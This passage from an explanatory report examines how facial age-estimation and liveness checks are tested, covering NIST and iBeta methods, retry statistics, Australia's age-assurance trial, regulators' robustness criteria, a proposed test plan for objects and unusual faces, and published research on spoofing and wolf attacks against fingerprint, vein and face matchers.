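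The report's stated exclusions also include the effects of disguises, cosmetics and presentation attacks, the mechanisms meant to detect attacks, and interactive sessions in which a person can face the camera again after a refusal. NIST tests presentation attack detection (PAD) in a separate programme.

A minority of the images in the visa set are photographs of paper photographs. These are close to spoofs, and the liveness stage of an age check should reject them. In this test, though, the correct answer is the age of the person in the print, and an algorithm that returns no estimate adds to its failure rate. That is reasonable for a study of age models, but the task is very different from controlling access to a website.

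Intellicheck's 0.2% is therefore an estimate of how often its age model would classify an underage male traveller, photographed by a border officer, as 25 or over. It does not measure the chance that a minor gets past an age check.

### How a laboratory attacks a liveness check

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the standard for testing presentation attack detection (PAD) and reporting the results. It covers only attacks presented to the capture device, and does not assess the security of the whole system (ISO/IEC, 2023).

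ISO/IEC 30107-3 has no levels, although suppliers often advertise "Level 1" or "Level 2" compliance with it. VU Security's glossary entry *ISO/IEC 30107-3* calls such claims the industry's most repeated mistake. The levels belong to iBeta's own testing programme. iBeta (2022) describes Level 1 as a test against basic attacks by laymen, and Level 2 as a test against attackers with more knowledge and specialised materials. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, iBeta has since added a Level 3 for sophisticated, targeted attacks, beginning with face systems.

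Unidata's blog post *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards* lists printed photographs, selfies on a phone screen and simple paper masks among the Level 1 attacks. A typical test uses about six types of attack, with materials that cost no more than 30 dollars. A product passes if it stops every attack and wrongly rejects no more than 15% of genuine attempts.

iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) shows how such a test runs:

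1. The people whose faces the laboratory copies cooperate fully, and supply high-quality photographs and videos of themselves.
2. The tester makes one genuine presentation, followed by three attacks.
3. The tester repeats this until each type of attack has had 150 attempts, alongside 50 genuine presentations, or until eight hours have passed.
4. The device displays "Live", "Fake" or "Undecided". An attack succeeds only if the result is "Live".

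Iris ID's product stopped all 900 attacks. ID R&D's *iBeta Tested Liveness Detection* describes a Level 2 test with the same number of attempts for each type. None of the 1,500 attacks on two devices succeeded.

Genuine presentations are important to the method because a product that rejected everybody would stop every attack. The 15% allowance is generous, since a product could turn away 45 of 300 genuine presentations and still pass.

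These tests were developed for identity systems, and iBeta's *Biometric Spoofing/PAD Testing* defines attacks in terms of impostors and watch lists. According to Unidata, when iBeta tests a complete system, it measures how often an attack passes every stage and is matched to the victim. For an age check, the equivalent would be the share of attacks that end with an accepted age.

A laboratory could add drawn-on thumbs as another type of attack under this procedure, and a pen is well within the budget of 30 dollars.

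### What a perfect score leaves open

If each attack has a true success rate of p, and attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can find the highest rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts this gives 0.99%. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts.) So a perfect score in 300 attempts still allows a true rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. The last column below shows how often someone who tries ten times would get through at that highest rate:

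| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible true rate | Chance of at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 900 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

Iris ID's 900 attacks consisted of six types with 150 attempts each, so for any one type, such as paper masks, the relevant row is the first, not the third. The true rate may well be far below 2%, but the test is too small to show it.

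A small error rate per attempt can become a large one when users can retry. If each attempt has a 5% chance of fooling the check, a user who makes ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting through at least once.

Real attempts are only partly independent. Suppose testers draw faces on 20 thumbs and show each thumb to the check ten times, and ten of the 200 attempts succeed. If all ten successes come from one thumb, more attempts might not have helped the other 19. If ten thumbs succeed once each, half the thumbs passed within ten tries. The usual error rate is 5% in both cases, so testers should also report the share of objects that succeed at least once.

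The same problem affects perfect scores. If none of the 200 attempts succeeds, the formula gives a limit of about 1.5%. But the test used only 20 thumbs, so the check could still accept up to 14% of all thumbs. More attempts with the same 20 thumbs would do little to lower that figure.

Age estimates for real faces also vary randomly. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the six 2024 algorithms on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina takes every day. He is only one day older in each picture than in the last, but the estimates changed by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years from one day to the next, depending on the algorithm. All six overestimated his age in almost every picture.

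These results come from only one man, but they suggest that, with a bare face, a minor whose estimates centre just below the threshold can expect to cross it after a few attempts, while someone whose estimates centre ten years below it gains very little from trying again.

### Why two good test results don't multiply

Multiplying the error rates of separate stages gives their combined error rate only if their errors are independent. If a face detector accepts 2% of objects and a liveness check independently accepts 5%, both would accept about one object in 1,000.

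Suppose a test set contains 100 objects, including two thumbs with drawn-on faces and three plain hands. The detector accepts only the two thumbs, an error rate of 2%. The liveness check, tested separately, accepts the thumbs and the hands because all five are living skin, an error rate of 5%. Multiplying the two rates would give a combined error rate of 0.1%, but both thumbs pass both stages, so the actual rate is 2%, or 20 times higher.

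The correct formula uses the liveness check's error rate on the objects that get that far:

P(both accept) = P(detector accepts) × P(liveness check accepts, given that the detector accepted)

In the example, the second factor is 100%. The liveness check's good record on shoes and cups makes no difference, because the detector has already rejected them.

Splitting the work between laboratories leaves the same gap. NIST's photographs are all meant to show faces, and in a typical PAD test every living thing in front of the camera is a person with a face. A supplier can get results from both tests without learning how its product responds to a living thing without a face.

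### Australia tests the tools, then the platforms

Before its ban on social media for under-16s took effect, Australia commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which ran in 2024 and 2025. KJR, a testing firm in Melbourne, tested age-assurance tools on more than 1,000 Australians, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check*. The trial concluded in 2025 that the technology could work when carefully chosen and implemented. Its final report described the systems as generally secure against spoofing but not infallible, since methods of attack change quickly. This general assessment does not show how often each type of attack succeeds.

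Some of the trial's advisers warned that it never tested real-world circumvention, such as a 14-year-old typing in a false date of birth. A liveness check can't stop children who avoid it this way, however accurate it is.

KJR's follow-up in 2026 supports them. Its team opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms covered by the law, declaring an age of 16 each time. "Not once have we been asked to verify our age," Andrew Hammond, a director at KJR, told Reuters. The tenth platform, the Australian live-streaming service Kick, refused to open an account without proof of age.

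This is good evidence that nine platforms let people sign up without checking their stated age, and Kick's refusal shows that a platform can do otherwise. It is weaker evidence about what happens after sign-up, when platforms also infer users' ages from their activity and are supposed to send likely minors for closer checks. The article doesn't give the testers' ages or describe how they used the accounts. If the testers were adults and behaved like adults, a system that didn't flag them was working correctly.

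The Next Web cites a separate survey of Australians aged 12 to 15 that fills part of that gap. Three months into the ban, over 85% of them still used social media, mostly by claiming to be over 16.

Like the Molly Rose Foundation's survey, these findings don't measure how accurate face scans are. But a regulator who wants to know how many children get in has to include those who were never checked.

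### What standards and regulators require

ISO/IEC 27566 is a family of standards for age assurance. Hanaoka and colleagues list three parts, which cover the general framework, architecture and benchmarking. The framework, published in 2025, lists security as a core characteristic of an age assurance system, so a provider who follows it has to consider circumvention. It doesn't set a limit on how often photographs or objects may pass a check.

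IEEE 2089.1, a 2024 standard for online age verification, ties its requirements to levels of confidence, so a service that poses a greater risk to children can demand a stronger check. A buyer would still need test results for particular attacks to know how a product handles them.

Guidance from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, comes closest to addressing the problem of a thumb passing a facial age check. The guidance, issued under the Online Safety Act, requires certain age checks to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Robustness is how well a method works in real conditions. Ofcom expects services to test a method in several environments and to take steps against workarounds that are easily accessible to children and that children can reasonably be expected to use.

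A method that needs only a pen and a thumb is easily accessible to children, and once a clip like the one Al Jazeera described has spread, it is reasonable to expect that some will try it. A service that never tested for it would struggle to argue that it had met Ofcom's criterion. But Ofcom sets no numerical pass mark, so even a service that stops 99% of such attempts can't be certain that it has done enough.

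### A test plan for objects and unusual faces

A test with non-face inputs could use most of iBeta's method, including a fixed number of attempts for each type of attack, with attempts by genuine users in between. For every attempt, testers should also record whether the detector returned a face, the liveness result, the estimated age, and whether the user got in. Otherwise they may misread a refusal. If a site for adults refuses a thumb because the age model estimated it at 14, the system has still treated the thumb as a person, and it might admit a different thumb that it estimates at 30.

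| Part of the plan | What testers do | Does published practice include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | Present 300 different objects, including some that resemble faces | Only in research on face detectors, not in NIST's age evaluation or iBeta's published methods |
| Near-face drawings | Draw faces on thumbs, palms and knees of people of different ages and skin tones | No |
| Animals | Present live animals and photographs of animals, and count them separately | No |
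| Blank frames | Cover the lens, or film a plain wall or a dark room | No |
| Unusual faces | Compare refusals of people with and without facial differences | Partly: NIST compares sexes and regions of birth |
| Retries | Present each input ten times and count the inputs that ever succeed | Partly: iBeta repeats attacks but reports the rate per attempt |
| Whole system | Use the public app with the platform's real settings | Partly: KJR tested sign-up, and some researchers have tested live services |
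| Updates | Repeat the tests on every new version | Partly: developers may send NIST new versions, but don't have to |

"No" in this table means that neither NIST's age evaluation nor iBeta's published methods include the test. Suppliers may run such tests privately, and those that do could easily publish the results.

The plan requires 300 different objects because 300 attempts with one coffee cup would mostly show how the check responds to that cup. Drawings should come from many volunteers for the same reason. Sixty people making five drawings each would provide 300 inputs, but testers should also report how many of the 60 passed the check with at least one drawing. They should keep some of the drawings secret, as NIST does with most of its attack types in PAD tests, so that developers can't train on them.

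The pass mark should depend on how many attempts the platform allows. If it allows three, and no more than 1% of these users should get through, the success rate per attempt has to be 0.33% or lower. Testers would need about 900 attempts without a success to support a claim that the rate is that low.

Testers should count results for live animals and photographs of animals separately, because the liveness check can stop a photograph of a dog but is unlikely to reject a live one. If they combined the results, a good liveness check's rejections could hide the fact that the face detector accepts dogs.

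Blank frames, such as those from a covered lens, are the easiest test to run and the simplest to judge, because the system should never return an age for one. Rejecting them all doesn't turn away real users, since no face looks like a blank frame. If the system returns an age even once, the developer should check whether the software runs the age model after the detector has found nothing, as DEX did.

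**People with unusual faces** should take the check on the same phones, in the same light and with the same number of retries as a comparison group. Small groups seriously limit what these tests can show. If a check accepted all of 60 people with facial differences, their true refusal rate could still be almost 5%. Results for each condition would be even less certain, so testers would probably have to combine data from several rounds. They should also record whether the people refused could complete the alternative method.

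To test the whole system, testers need the app that the public uses, on ordinary phones, with the platform's permission. A supplier's demonstration page may lack some of the app's security controls, which is why the Melbourne tests with the "old man" masks were hard to interpret. Testers should also begin at sign-up, as KJR did, and note whether the platform asks for a face scan at all.

Updates matter because a new version can be more accurate on average but less accurate for underage people. Biometric Update's comparison of NIST results has two examples. Paravision's newer algorithm cut overall error from 4.5 to 3.0 years, but the share of underage women it estimated to be 25 or over in border photographs rose from 0.6% to 1.0%. Shufti's newer version became much more accurate for people aged 65 and over, but its average error for children rose from 2.9 to 11.9 years.

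According to its programme page, NIST accepts at most one new submission from each developer every four months, but an app can change far more often. iBeta's letter for Iris ID identifies the version it tested as FacePAD v2.4.2. After an update, testers should run the old and new versions on the same inputs and list every input whose result changed. They should also add new objects each time, because the developer may have trained the new version on the earlier objects.

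## Objects accepted by fingerprint, vein and face matching systems

Other biometric systems also accept objects. Researchers have been getting fingerprint readers to accept fake fingers for more than two decades, and a finger-vein reader once accepted a radish. Unlike age checks, however, these systems have the protection of comparing each input with a stored record of a particular person.

### Gelatine fingers and radish sticks

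A fingerprint system enrols a finger by scanning it and storing a summary called a template. Later, it compares a new scan with the template and accepts the scan if the two are similar enough.

*Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (Matsumoto et al., 2002) reports that all 11 fingerprint devices tested, which had optical or capacitive sensors, accepted fake gelatine fingers at "extremely high rates". The fakes copied the ridges of real fingers. Some were made from prints left on glass, so the fingers' owners didn't have to cooperate.

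Matsumoto (2005) reports that at least 19 fingerprint devices had accepted artificial fingers and three iris readers had accepted irises printed on paper. The source is *On Biometric Authentication in Financial Transactions*, a presentation in Japanese to Japan's Financial Services Agency.

A gelatine finger is like a photograph of an adult shown to an age check. It has the enrolled person's ridges, so the matcher correctly finds a similarity, and only a liveness check can reject it. The same group's test of a vein reader is more like showing an age check a thumb with a face drawn on it, because the test objects weren't copies of anyone.

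A vein reader shines near-infrared light through a finger. Blood in the veins absorbs some of the light, so the veins look dark to the camera. The group tested a Hitachi product with an advertised false match rate of 0.0001%, or one in a million. They enrolled finger-sized sticks of daikon radish and cylinders of resin mixed with artificial snow, then presented each object again 100 times:

| Object enrolled and presented again | Times accepted out of 100 |
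|---|---|
| Human middle finger | 91 |
| Radish stick, enrolled the same day | 100 |
| Radish stick, enrolled a week earlier | 98 |
| Resin cylinder, 18 mm | 100 |
| Resin cylinder, 15 mm | 100 |

The vein reader recognised the radishes more reliably than the finger. But each object was compared only with its own template, so the test doesn't show that a radish could match a person's template. The system failed at enrolment, when it should have refused to create a template for a radish. Matsumoto points out that operators often choose settings that keep failed enrolments and false rejections rare, and that liveness detection can fail to reject an object with those settings. The test covered one product more than 20 years ago, so it is weak evidence about vein readers sold today.

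An age check is more like enrolment than matching. During an age check or enrolment, the system has no template of the user, so it has to decide from the scan alone whether it shows the right kind of thing.

### The worst input instead of the average person

The usual security figure for a matcher is the false match rate (FMR), the chance that one person's scan matches another person's template. Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, argued that this average can hide a serious weakness. They call an input that falsely matches several people's templates a wolf, and define the wolf attack probability (WAP) as the success rate of the best possible wolf. For an input s and a template t:

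FMR = average over real people's scans s of [average over templates t of P(s matches t)]

WAP = maximum over all possible inputs s of [average over templates t of P(s matches t)]

The inputs in the second formula include objects and synthetic images as well as people. The attacker knows how the algorithm works but nothing about the victim's finger or face.

Suppose a system has 1,000 enrolled people and the average stranger matches one of them, so the FMR is 0.1%. If somebody finds a piece of plastic that matches 400 of the enrolled people, the WAP is at least 40%, but the FMR is still 0.1% because it only counts comparisons between people.

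Une and colleagues calculated the difference for a simple fingerprint matcher. The matcher compares minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, and each minutia has one of 400 positions and one of four directions. A template has 40 minutiae, and an input must match at least 25 of them in both position and direction. Nalini Ratha and colleagues had earlier estimated that a random input with 40 minutiae would match with a negligible probability of 2⁻⁸⁰.

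But an attacker could present an input with a minutia at all 400 positions. Every position in the template would then match, and only the directions would be left to chance. On average, a quarter of the 40 directions, or 10, would be right. The chance of getting at least 25 right is about 2⁻²¹, or one in two million. If the threshold were 10, this input would match more than half of all templates.

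Ratha and colleagues had said that such an overloaded input would be easy to detect and reject, and a limit on the number of minutiae would indeed stop this wolf. But the matcher has no such limit, just as a basic age model does not check whether its input contains a face.

One vein-matching algorithm labels each part of an image as vein, background or ambiguous, and counts a mismatch only where one image has vein and the other has background. An input that is ambiguous everywhere therefore has a mismatch score of zero against every template. Une and colleagues call this input a universal wolf. They found it only for the matching algorithm and did not show that a camera could produce it.

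In *Security evaluation of a finger vein authentication algorithm against wolf attack*, Otsuka, Ohki and colleagues later tried this with a physical object and an experimental vein reader they had built. They set the threshold so that the false match and false rejection rates were both 1.6%. Their object matched 51.6% of 280 images from 70 real fingers. Noise and uneven light kept it from matching the rest. They used only one image of the object, so the result doesn't show how much the rate would vary between scans.

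### Master prints and master faces

To find fingerprint wolves, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, trained a neural network to generate pictures of fingerprints. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for pictures that a commercial matcher, VeriFinger, would match with as many people as possible. They targeted the kind of small sensor used in phones, which scans only part of a finger. Such a system stores several partial prints per finger, and an input has to match only one of them.

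The dataset had 12 partial prints for each of 720 people. The researchers ran the search on half the people and tested the results on the other half. The table shows the share of people in the test half whom a single generated print matched. The second column gives a rough estimate of the share an ordinary stranger's print would match, given 12 independent chances at the stated FMR.

| FMR setting | Ordinary print (calculated) | Generated print, VeriFinger | Generated print, Bozorth3 | Generated print, Innovatrics |
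|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 76.7% | 31.4% | 25.3% |

At the middle setting, a single generated print matched 81 of 360 people. That is 225 times the FMR, but a fairer comparison is with the 1.2% for an ordinary print in the second column, which is about 19 times lower. Generated prints did much worse on the two matchers that the search hadn't used, except for one from a network trained on inked fingerprints, which matched 23% of people on Bozorth3 at the middle setting.

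Bontrager and colleagues also gave the matchers pictures of random noise, which failed because the matchers found no minutiae in them. The successful pictures each took three days of searching to produce, and the researchers tested them as digital images, not as objects on a sensor.

Similar searches have produced "master faces". *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) reports that, in some cases, a single generated face matched more than 20% of the people in a standard collection called LFW. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues suggest that such faces come from crowded areas of the feature space, where a network gives many people similar features.

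Newer face recognition networks seem to have fewer such areas. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022), Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues tested published master faces on six newer networks. At an FMR of 0.1%, each face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average, compared with 17–22% in the earlier work, and its scores were similar to those of an ordinary stranger. The attackers hadn't optimised these faces for the six networks, so the test doesn't rule out that a new search against one of them could find faces that match more people.

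### Near a template or above a threshold

Matchers and age checks use different rules. For an input x, a template t, a maximum distance r and an age threshold T:

matcher accepts if distance(x, t) ≤ r

age check accepts if estimated age(x) ≥ T

A matcher accepts only inputs whose features lie close to one point, while an age check accepts any input whose features fall on one side of a boundary, however far from it they are.

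The difference in size can be very large. Face recognition networks commonly represent each face as a point on a sphere. In three dimensions, if the sphere has radius 1, the share of its surface within a distance r of a template is r²/4, which is 4% when r is 0.4. A flat boundary through the centre leaves 50% on each side. Real networks use hundreds of dimensions, where the share near a template is almost zero but the share on each side of the boundary is still 50%.

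An object that passes an age check can be used for any number of accounts, while a radish enrolled in a matching system would open only the account it was enrolled on.

Half of all objects would not necessarily pass an age check, because objects don't produce features spread evenly over a sphere. The experiments on unfamiliar images suggest that many objects may produce an estimate near the average training age, which could be above or below the threshold. The face detector and liveness check also run before the age estimate and may reject nearly all objects. Roblox's system also has more than one threshold, because its 13–15 age group has both a lower and an upper boundary.

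The wolf attack probability doesn't carry over directly either. A 40-year-old will pass almost any check for adults, so the maximum over all inputs is close to 100% even for a perfect system. A useful version would cover only the inputs that the check should refuse:

worst-case acceptance = maximum over inputs that should be refused of P(age check accepts)

Nobody can test every such input, so the highest rate testers find is only a lower bound on the true maximum. NIST's false positive rates for minors are more like a false match rate (FMR), because they average over photographs of real people.

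Matchers also have a defence that age checks can't use. A matcher can compare an input with many other people's templates and reject it if too many match, because a real finger shouldn't match many people. Millions of adults correctly get the same result from an age check, so a common result isn't suspicious.

### Is an age estimate biometric data?

People also disagree about whether the law should treat age estimation like face recognition. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position: Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data*, argues that it should not, because age models identify people very poorly. He works for Sumsub, which sells an age estimator that he included in his tests.

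Marshalkin tested 14 models, including age estimators, general image models and the face recognition network ArcFace. He measured how well each model's internal features could be used to identify whether two photographs showed the same person. With the threshold set to a false match rate of 1%, ArcFace missed 0.23% of the matching pairs in LFW, while the age models missed between 27% and 95%. On pairs taken up to 30 years apart, they missed at least 96%. American federal guidelines for identity checks require a false match rate of at most 0.01% and recommend missing fewer than 5% of matching pairs.

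These results support the claim that the tested models would be useless for identity checks. But Marshalkin's claim that they perform "at or near chance" is too strong. At a false match rate of 1%, random guessing would miss 99% of matching pairs, while Sumsub's model missed only 27%.

In a second experiment, he left each model's features unchanged and trained a small network on top of them to recognise people. The miss rate for Sumsub's model on LFW fell from 27% to 2%, so its features do contain information about identity. The model still performed poorly on harder pictures, and its miss rate was 17% even on LFW at the stricter FMR of 0.01%. Marshalkin replies that the added network turns the age model into a new face recognition system, and that by the same logic an ordinary photograph would count as biometric data. This is a reasonable legal argument, but it implies that somebody with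 access to the features could misuse them.

He describes regulators and laws as divided, partly over whether the purpose of a system matters or what it could do:

| Law or regulator | Position, according to Marshalkin |
|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Defines biometric data by whether it can identify someone, but applies stricter rules only when identification is the purpose |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Found in 2022 that Yoti's estimates fell outside the stricter rules, but left open whether they involve biometric data; in 2024 said protections may apply wherever identification is possible |
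| European Data Protection Board | Exempted systems that only classify people in its 2019 guidelines, then took a broader view in its 2022 guidelines |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Includes data from which someone could reasonably identify a person |
| Illinois | Covers scans of face geometry, whatever their purpose |
| France's CNIL | Rejected age-estimation cameras in tobacco shops in 2025 as unnecessary and disproportionate, without settling the category |

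These positions address the legal question of whether a model's features can tell one person from another. Whether an age check accepts a thumb doesn't affect them, because that depends on whether the system can tell a face from something else. The Hitachi vein reader enrolled a radish despite an advertised false match rate of one in a million. An age model that can't identify anyone could be equally bad at rejecting objects, or much better.

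The legal category can still affect which defences a company is willing to use. Marshalkin wants regulators to treat stored templates differently from features that a model discards within milliseconds. A platform would have to store something from each scan and compare it with later ones to notice that the same thumb, or the same adult helper, has passed the check for 50 accounts. A platform that leaves face scans on the phone, as Discord says it does, can't make that comparison.
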